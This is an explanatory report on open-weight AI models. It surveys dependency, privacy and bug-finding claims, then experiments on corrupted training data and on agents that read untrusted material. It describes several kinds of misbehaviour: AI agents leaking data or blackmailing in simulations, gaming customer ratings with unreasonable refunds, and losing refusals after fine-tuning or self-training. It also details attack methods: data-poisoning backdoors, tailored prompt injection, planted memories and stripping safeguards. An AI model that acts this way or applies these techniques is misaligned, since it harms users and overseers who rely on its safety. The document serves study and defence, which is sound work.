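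A downloaded model will keep working, but its owner still relies on the developer for a better version. The House chairs write that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. CFG warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. A customer's own government could also forbid a model's use. For example, the House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

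Switching away from an open-weight model can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. How an agent is built may affect switching speed as much as whether its weights are open. A firm that has tested its harness with a second model can change suppliers faster than one that has downloaded a model but never tried another.

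### Privacy

Anthropic also says in its statement about the order that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. The company acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine does not have to accept such terms.

The privacy benefit depends on where the model runs. A customer who uses Z.ai's own service sends data to Z.ai, even though the weights are public. The House committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company runs the models on American servers. But Airbnb uses service providers' infrastructure, so it still has to trust another company. Even when the model runs locally, an agent can send private data out through a search tool or an email.

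An organisation can isolate a model further by running it on a network cut off from the internet. The House committees found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four developers this way. A hospital could do the same with patients' records, though it would lose any tool that needs the internet. These examples show that open weights allow private use, but they do not measure how many leaks such use prevents. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations, some with local models and others with hosted ones.

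### Software flaws found for defenders

Supporters of open release argue that it equips defenders, and Z.ai publishes figures that appear to support them. Its disclosure ledger, *披露账本*, lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects: 107 critical, 990 high, 1,286 medium and 53 low in severity. The oldest dates from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 on real software. It describes 1,097 of the flaws as "medium-to-high" in severity, but the ledger lists all 1,097 as high or critical.

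About 2% of the ledger's entries (53) are public. Outsiders can check these, which include flaws in the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser. Several have CVE numbers, which are identifiers from a widely used public catalogue of software flaws. The ledger's overview does not give the number of flaws that the software's maintainers have confirmed or fixed. The other 2,383 may well be real, since security researchers often keep a flaw private until a fix is ready to avoid helping attackers. For now, though, Z.ai is the only source for their number and severity.

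Even if every entry is correct, the ledger is mainly evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, not of the benefit of publishing its weights. SC Media reported the total on 17 August. A day later, only trusted partners had access to the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai could have found and reported the same flaws without releasing the model.

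The article suggests that companies could scan their own software more cheaply, a benefit that depends more on releasing the weights. This would matter most to organisations that can't afford a closed model or aren't allowed to send their code to an outside service. Better evidence would be a count of the flaws such organisations found with downloaded models and repaired before anyone exploited them.

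### Research that needs the weights, and research that also needs the data

Some safety research requires researchers to examine or change the weights. AISI puts some of its Model Transparency team's work in this category, and tampering tests also belong there. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how weakening the safeguards of Zhipu's newest model, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Outsiders can only run this kind of test on a model they can modify. The result is useful partly because criminals can modify the model too, so it would be odd to count it purely as a benefit of release.

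Other safety research does not require a model's weights to be published. AISI ran its cyberattack tests on both closed and open models, because it only needed to send each model instructions and observe what it did. OpenAI already had the weights of gpt-oss, so it could study the model's worst-case risks before releasing it.

Questions about where a model's behaviour came from usually require the training data too.

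| Possible benefit | Are open weights enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model after its supplier withdraws it | Yes | Hardware or a willing host |
| Keeping prompts away from the developer | Yes | A machine or host that the user trusts |
| Adapting a model to a firm's work | Yes | Suitable examples and staff who can check the result |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Yes | Expertise and computing power |
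| Tracing a false claim or backdoor to the text that taught it | No | The training data |
| Measuring what one dataset contributed | No | The data, the training code and enough computing power to train again |
| Checking whether people agreed to the use of their text | No | Records of where the data came from |

Public datasets allowed Lin and colleagues to train a family of rerankers called Gaggle from scratch, mostly on a handful of graphics processors. Rerankers sort search results so that an agent reads the most relevant ones first. Gaggle performed competitively with rerankers built on other developers' open-weight models.

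Lin and colleagues' data and code are all public, so another team can remove one dataset, retrain the model and see what changes. Nobody outside Moonshot or Zhipu can do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. But Lin and colleagues' project covered only search. Repeating such an experiment on a general-purpose model the size of GLM-5.3 would take far more computing power than most researchers have, even if Zhipu published all of its data.

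## Experiments on training with bad data

To find out what bad data does to a model, researchers train copies of the same model on different data and give them all the same tests. One copy, the control, gets good or neutral data. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from the bad data or from the extra training, since training on any data alters a model.

Most experiments below used open-weight models, and some used closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Every effect appeared in at least one open-weight model, although emergent misalignment and subliminal learning were more consistent in closed models. Most tests measured answers in a chat, and only a few measured what an agent did with its tools.

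| Training data | Main effect | Open-weight models | Closed models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk social media posts | Weaker reasoning | Found | No test | No test |
| Ordinary fine-tuning data | Fewer refusals of harmful requests | Found | Found | Found |
| Narrow examples of bad work or advice | Misbehaviour on unrelated subjects | Found in some | Found | Found in a few scenarios |
| Unrelated output of another model | An inherited preference | Found in some | Found | Found |
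| Planted documents or examples | A hidden response to a trigger | Found | Found in fine-tuning | See next row |
| Planted records of agents at work | An agent that leaks data | Found | No test | Found |

### Junk web text

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial but popular posts damage a model. They started from a million public Twitter/X posts. Junk meant posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control data consisted of posts of over 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. Four small open-weight models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) continued their pre-training on about 1.2 million tokens of one kind or the other, and then on 5,000 ordinary instructions. For one of them, Llama 3 8B, the researchers also mixed the two kinds:

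| Share of junk | Hard science questions answered correctly | Score on long texts | Risk score for harmful requests (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2% | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1% | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2% | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3% | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1% | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2% | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Even training on the control posts made the model worse, and replacing 20% of them with junk did little further harm. When the model was trained only on junk, it did not reason before answering in 84% of the questions it got wrong. It may have learned this habit from short texts, but length doesn't seem to explain all the harm, because the science score fell by 16.6 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone and by 10 points when they selected by length alone.

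Posts that were low quality in the everyday sense did less harm. In a second comparison, a language model classified clickbait, conspiracy theories and other superficial posts as junk. Training only on these posts cut the science score from 76.6% to 67.7%, but replacing a fifth of them with better posts eliminated the loss.

The damage from the popular posts was hard to repair. After further training on 50,000 instructions, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the model's science score was still 17.3 points below its original level. The personality results are less convincing, because the model's psychopathy score on a questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after pure junk but also rose to 39.7 after the control posts.

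Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study and limit its conclusions to Twitter/X. Such posts are a small part of the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, so the result applies more directly to someone who continues training a small model on a single source of short messages.

### Training on the output of other models

As AI-written text spreads across the web, new models learn from more of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the loss of performance that results when several generations of models learn from the output of earlier ones.

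A very simple model shows how errors build up. Suppose it estimates only one number, the average invoice amount, from 1,000 real invoices. The estimate will be slightly wrong by chance, with an expected squared error of E. The next model is trained only on 1,000 invoices generated by the first, scattered around the first model's average. It inherits the first error and adds a new one of the same expected size, so its expected squared error is 2E. After G generations, the expected squared error is G × E.

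Now suppose each generation trains on all the data so far, including the 1,000 real invoices. In generation G, the newest batch is 1/G of the data, so it adds E/G² to the expected squared error. The total is E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds (π²/6)E, or about 1.64E. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

| Generation | Error if each model sees only the last one's output | Error if all data is kept | Error with the same amount of data, all real |
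|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 E | 1.00 E | 1.00 E |
| 10 | 10.00 E | 1.55 E | 0.10 E |
| 100 | 100.00 E | 1.63 E | 0.01 E |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes from the accumulating case that keeping the real data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, but it compares each mixture with an equal amount of purely real data (the third and fourth columns of the table). The two results can both be true because keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but synthetic data is still a poor substitute for the same amount of new real data.

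*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) likewise separates the question of whether old data stays in the training set from the question of what proportion of the data is real. The example also leaves out selection, in which a developer can discard bad output, such as generated code that doesn't run, before training on the rest.

### Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

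Even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards during fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions. They gave the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

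The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama after one pass of training on Alpaca, and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite what a model learned in safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with refusal. Adding 500 examples of refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still well above its original 5.5%. Doubling the number of refusals brought no further improvement.

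Those models are old, but newer ones show the same problem. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A test of medical skill alone would have missed this, because its score on medical questions barely changed (52.5% to 50.6%). Adjusting the weights afterwards raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, but in a separate run an overly strong adjustment left the model with a refusal rate of 13.5% and a medical score of 20.7%.

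Safety could also decline simply because fine-tuning damages a model in general. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this by changing a model's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had changed them. Fine-tuning raised the study's Korean-language measure of safety drift, but the random changes did not detectably raise it, so the direction of the change in the weights matters as well as its size. The measure also rose in the model Tiny Aya Global after training, even though the training made it better at summarising news.

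*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same weakness in agents. Training on harmless-looking records of agents at work made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks, across several models and domains. Adding a suitable prefix to the start of the agent's response restored refusals. The invoice firm should therefore test its model's refusals again after fine-tuning.

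### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments above, someone still had to ask for something harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects without being asked to. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

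Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight main questions after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. On those eight, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another model scored the completions. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

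GPT-4o became clearly more misaligned. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open-weight Qwen models.

The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training early enough to avoid it and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

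These results suggest that small models are fairly safe from the effect, but experiments with other kinds of data do not bear this out. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, including incorrect financial advice. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

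shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.217 for Gemma-3-4B, with no clear link to model size. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

The two studies agree more about insecure code than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues' models had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions after training on insecure code. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were also more susceptible to medical data, so the studies still disagree about the effect of model size. Their tests also differ, since Domingues and colleagues used prompts aimed at particular behaviours.

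Other experiments confirm that training on bad advice can affect models of moderate size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B were much more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests after training on harmful medical advice than after training on correct advice.

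Some of the scores are easy to misread. Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425 for deception represents an actual rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, because the models' deception rates before fine-tuning were already between 46% and 70%. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for some of its high score.

Qwen3.8-27B barely changed (0.001), possibly because of the training method. Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at their setting trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In Qwen3.8-27B, it left an important part of 48 of the 64 layers untouched. The model might change more under a method that trains all the weights.

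Other replications have been weak or unstable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson that found misalignment in well under 1% of answers from open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced the effect but found that it depended on superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but mostly because of differences in response length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also describes research in which three common remedies reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it reappeared in response to particular prompts.

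The evidence on agents is narrower. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use and put it in simulated situations where it could leak information or blackmail someone. The trained model did these things more often than the original, and removing the harmful actions from the training data made no meaningful difference. Even records of benign tool use had an effect, so the harmful actions cannot be the only cause. None of the models schemed or faked good behaviour in separate tests.

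### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student is never given the instruction, but it may name that animal as its favourite more often than before.

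One proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it produces, and that training the student to match those digits also shifts its weights towards favouring the animal. A person checking the lists would see only numbers, with no mention of the animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in the closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues extended it to more animals but found it fragile. With the best LoRA setting, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. When they removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

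It is less clear whether this explains the results in closed models. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the method as training all the weights. If that is right, LoRA cannot be the cause in GPT-4o.

Agents can also pick up preferences riskier than a favourite animal. Developers often train a small, cheap agent on records of a stronger one at work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the stronger agent had an unsafe preference. The researchers kept only safe records and removed telltale keywords, but the smaller agent still acquired the preference. In one setting, its first choice was a command that changes who may use a file, even though other commands were available. In two other settings, the agent chose a plan but didn't carry it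 out, so those results show what it chose, not what damage it would cause.

### Poisoned documents

In most of the cases above, nobody planted the bad data. Earlier research on deliberate poisoning assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, designed to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appears. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

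The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. As a share of the training data, that is:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in every | 28,600 | 619,000 |

Poisoning 0.1% of the large model's training data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set, which is a far larger share than their experiment needed.

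However, the implanted behaviour was weak. Gibberish is a nuisance, and users would notice it. The researchers chose this effect because they could measure it during pre-training, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German slowly faded as training continued on clean text. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, since GLM-5's pre-training covered about 100 times as much text as that of the largest model in the main experiment.

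The fine-tuning results are more worrying. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Here too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused these requests, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the backdoor.

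### Backdoors in agent training data

An agent with a backdoor can take harmful actions as well as write bad text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that secretly sent a user's information to an outside server when a trigger appeared in something they read. The agents ran on open-weight Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Some handled simulated requests to a shop or an airline, and others carried out tasks on test websites.

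In the shop setting, the training data came from about 4,000 records of successful tasks. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, and with 80 it worked in about 1% of tasks. With 100, or 2.5% of the data, it worked in 97%. For the web agents, which had about 45,000 training examples, the backdoor began to work with 225 poisoned examples and succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454.

The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, and more than the same models before fine-tuning, so developers would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Larger models were no more resistant. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked in 47% of tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model and in over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

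An attacker can corrupt an agent's training data without having access to it. Many developers collect training examples by letting a strong agent explore websites or use tools. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in that environment that sometimes made the strong agent leak data, then trained a weaker agent on the records. When shown the same instructions, the weaker agent obeyed them in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks before training, and in 100% and about 92% afterwards.

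The attacker may also poison a model before a firm downloads it. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many parties, any of which could add a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found that after further training on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked in over 90% of airline tasks and in all web tasks. But these models had been very heavily poisoned, with bad data making up a quarter or half of their earlier training data. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a model trained on 5% poisoned data. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked in more than 99% of tasks. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing tasks and did nothing to discourage it from leaking data along the way.

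Screening the data helped only in some cases. The best of four detection models caught 69% of the poisoned web records made through the hidden instructions, with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370 poisoned records, above the number at which the backdoor began to work. In the shop data, the most sensitive detector caught only 21% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones, largely because clean shop tasks also contain addresses and card numbers. A method that checked the weights for signs of tampering detected every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

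The experiments did not include a harness that restricted where an agent could send data. If the invoice firm allowed its agent to contact only approved addresses, this leak would fail even with the backdoor in place. A backdoor that used an approved tool, such as the firm's email, could still leak data.

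## Experiments on agents that read and remember untrusted data

An agent can go wrong because of something it reads, even if its weights contain no backdoor. To measure this, researchers give agents ordinary tasks, place a harmful instruction or a misleading record in the material they read, and count how often the agents act on it.

### Why an agent can mistake data for instructions

The invoice agent receives the firm's instructions and a supplier's email as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow the firm than the email. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the software forces the model to treat the email only as information. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this lack of separation between trusted instructions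 and untrusted data as an old problem in computer security.

The agent's work makes the distinction harder to draw. A genuine invoice contains requests ("pay within 30 days", "quote this reference") that the firm wants the agent to act on. A sentence giving new bank details could come from a supplier that has changed banks or from a thief. The agent can't tell which from the wording alone, so it would have to check something outside the email.

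### The HijackEval test

HijackEval is a private CAISI test in which an agent works in a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attack in this material and records whether the agent partly or fully carries out the attacker's task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for GLM-5.2, other open-weight models and closed US models.

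CAISI began with 31 attacks from public sources. It tested 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three hiding places (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each model and combination, CAISI tried the attacks on practice scenarios, picked the one that worked best and measured its success on new scenarios. A real attacker could rehearse the same way. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

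Developers can train their models to resist public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that searched for new attacks tailored to each model, testing one candidate after another. It ran the search five times and tracked the success rate of the best attack found so far. The search needed more candidates to find successful attacks on GLM-5.2 than on the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than on the closed US models. It covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, which supports only a cautious conclusion. CAISI says GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

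The gap between open and closed models may come from the safeguards around the models rather than from the weights. The closed models ran with the extra safeguards their providers add, while CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers and added none. The invoice firm would also start without added safeguards if it hosted its own model, so the comparison is useful to the firm. But it can't show whether the closed models would still do better without those safeguards.

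Earlier open-weight models did much worse. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. The announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, which matter to a deployer because rates of 1% and 12% would produce the same ratio as 8% and 96%.

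### A competition with more than 250,000 attempts

People may find attacks that an automated search misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, an assistant meant to look for urgent emails marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

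Participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack the models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once and that more capable models were not always harder to hijack. Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

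Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But a real attacker may try many times. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of hijacking Opus 4.5 and only 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sending 139 invoices would be easy if nobody at the firm noticed the failed attempts.

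Repeating an attack helps less than it would if attempts were independent. When CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have brought it to almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing. Tailoring attacks to the model made a bigger difference, raising the success rate from 11% to 81% in one set of office tasks. The tailored attacks also worked in other settings they weren't designed for.

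### Are open-weight models easier to hijack?

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, though models that couldn't process images skipped some scenarios. The attacks worked 53% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. Among closed models, they worked 51% of the time on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, but the developer's training seems to have mattered more than whether the weights were public.

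Newer results also show wide differences among open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, compares 11 of them in one harness with the same planted message. Across two sets of tasks, the message never hijacked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and hijacked Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at most 0.2% of the time. It hijacked Reflection's own model, Beam, 3.1% of the time in one set and 3.6% in the other, and Inkling 1T 43% and 45% of the time.

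In other comparisons between open and closed models, the models also differ in size and age. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in the material models use to write compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three open-weight models, 56% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. But the open-weight models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were much older than Claude Sonnet 5. The result matters to a firm that chooses a small model because it fits on cheap hardware, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

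Public weights give attackers a clear advantage because anyone can download the firm's base model and practise attacks on it for months, whereas the provider of a closed model may notice someone probing its service. Keeping weights private offers only partial protection, because attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

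### Planted memories

A hijacking normally ends when the harmful document leaves the agent's context, but memory can make it last. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the supposed preference might leak every invoice from then on.

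Yang and colleagues strung together simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and planted one instruction in something the agent read during the first task. They then watched what happened to it in five widely used memory systems. An attack counted only if the agent acted on the instruction in a later task, when it could have come only from memory. For the closed model GPT-5.6-Luna, the results were:

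| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Runs with at least one later success | The same, with a tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

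Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so the differences in outcome came mostly from whether the instruction was retrieved and whether the agent acted on it. Graphiti kept the original text but usually retrieved only short facts about how things were related, which often left the instruction out. Even when the instruction was retrieved, the agent acted on it in about a quarter of cases or fewer, until the attack was tailored to the memory system.

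The instruction also spread. An agent that acted on it might write a new note about what it had done, and that note would also contain the instruction. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these copies, so a bookkeeper who finds one bad note has to look for others that came from it.

Yang and colleagues also tried the tailored attacks on another closed model and on the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Planted instructions strongly affected these models too, and Graphiti was the least affected memory system with all four models. The choice of memory software therefore matters whether the firm uses an open or closed model. Attacks succeeded less often when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then acted on the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta, but 45% of runs with Memora still had at least one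 successful attack.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that planted memories moved answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases across ten agents. The same agents answered more than 91% of questions correctly when their memories were clean, so high accuracy on ordinary work doesn't show that an agent can resist this attack. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that storing and retrieving more material helps an agent with long tasks but gives an attacker more opportunities.

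Planted memories can still work after going unused for a long time. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted a memory in an email assistant. It was meant to have no effect until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then to make the assistant send the details to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, tailored attacks still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory system. Both models are closed. These rates are higher than most of Yang and colleagues' results, probably in part because each attack only had to work when the user raised the subject it was written for.

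### Lessons from misleading feedback

An agent can also learn something harmful without an attacker. Some agents keep records of past tasks and the ratings they received, and use them to decide what to do next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with such an agent, based on the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, the logs showed it treating refunds as a way to get good ratings.

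In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. Leading models, both open and closed, often chose whatever had earned good ratings before, even when it harmed the user or the company. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a person had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and suggested they breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models made such choices. The 60% figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real company, because the researchers wrote the histories to be misleading. The cases do show that agents can learn harmful behaviour from accurate records of past success.

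Useful lessons can also make an agent less safe. A coding agent running on the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from three rounds of programming tasks and then used the summaries as notes. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The weights had not changed, so clearing the notes would reverse the drop.

Self-training is harder to reverse. Shao and colleagues examined open-weight models that had generated their own practice tasks and trained on the results. All of them became less safe, even when the practice data contained nothing openly harmful, much as Qi and colleagues had found with ordinary instructions. The decline was gradual where the researchers tracked it. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its level before self-training. This problem is more relevant to open-weight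 models because agents need access to their own weights to change them, although a closed provider could build a similar system.

Agents that improve themselves may also collect software from the internet. Researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, the open-weight Qwen3-235B refused most often, but only 7.3% of the time. GPT-4o refused 0.3% of the time.

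### Outdated, contradictory and false records

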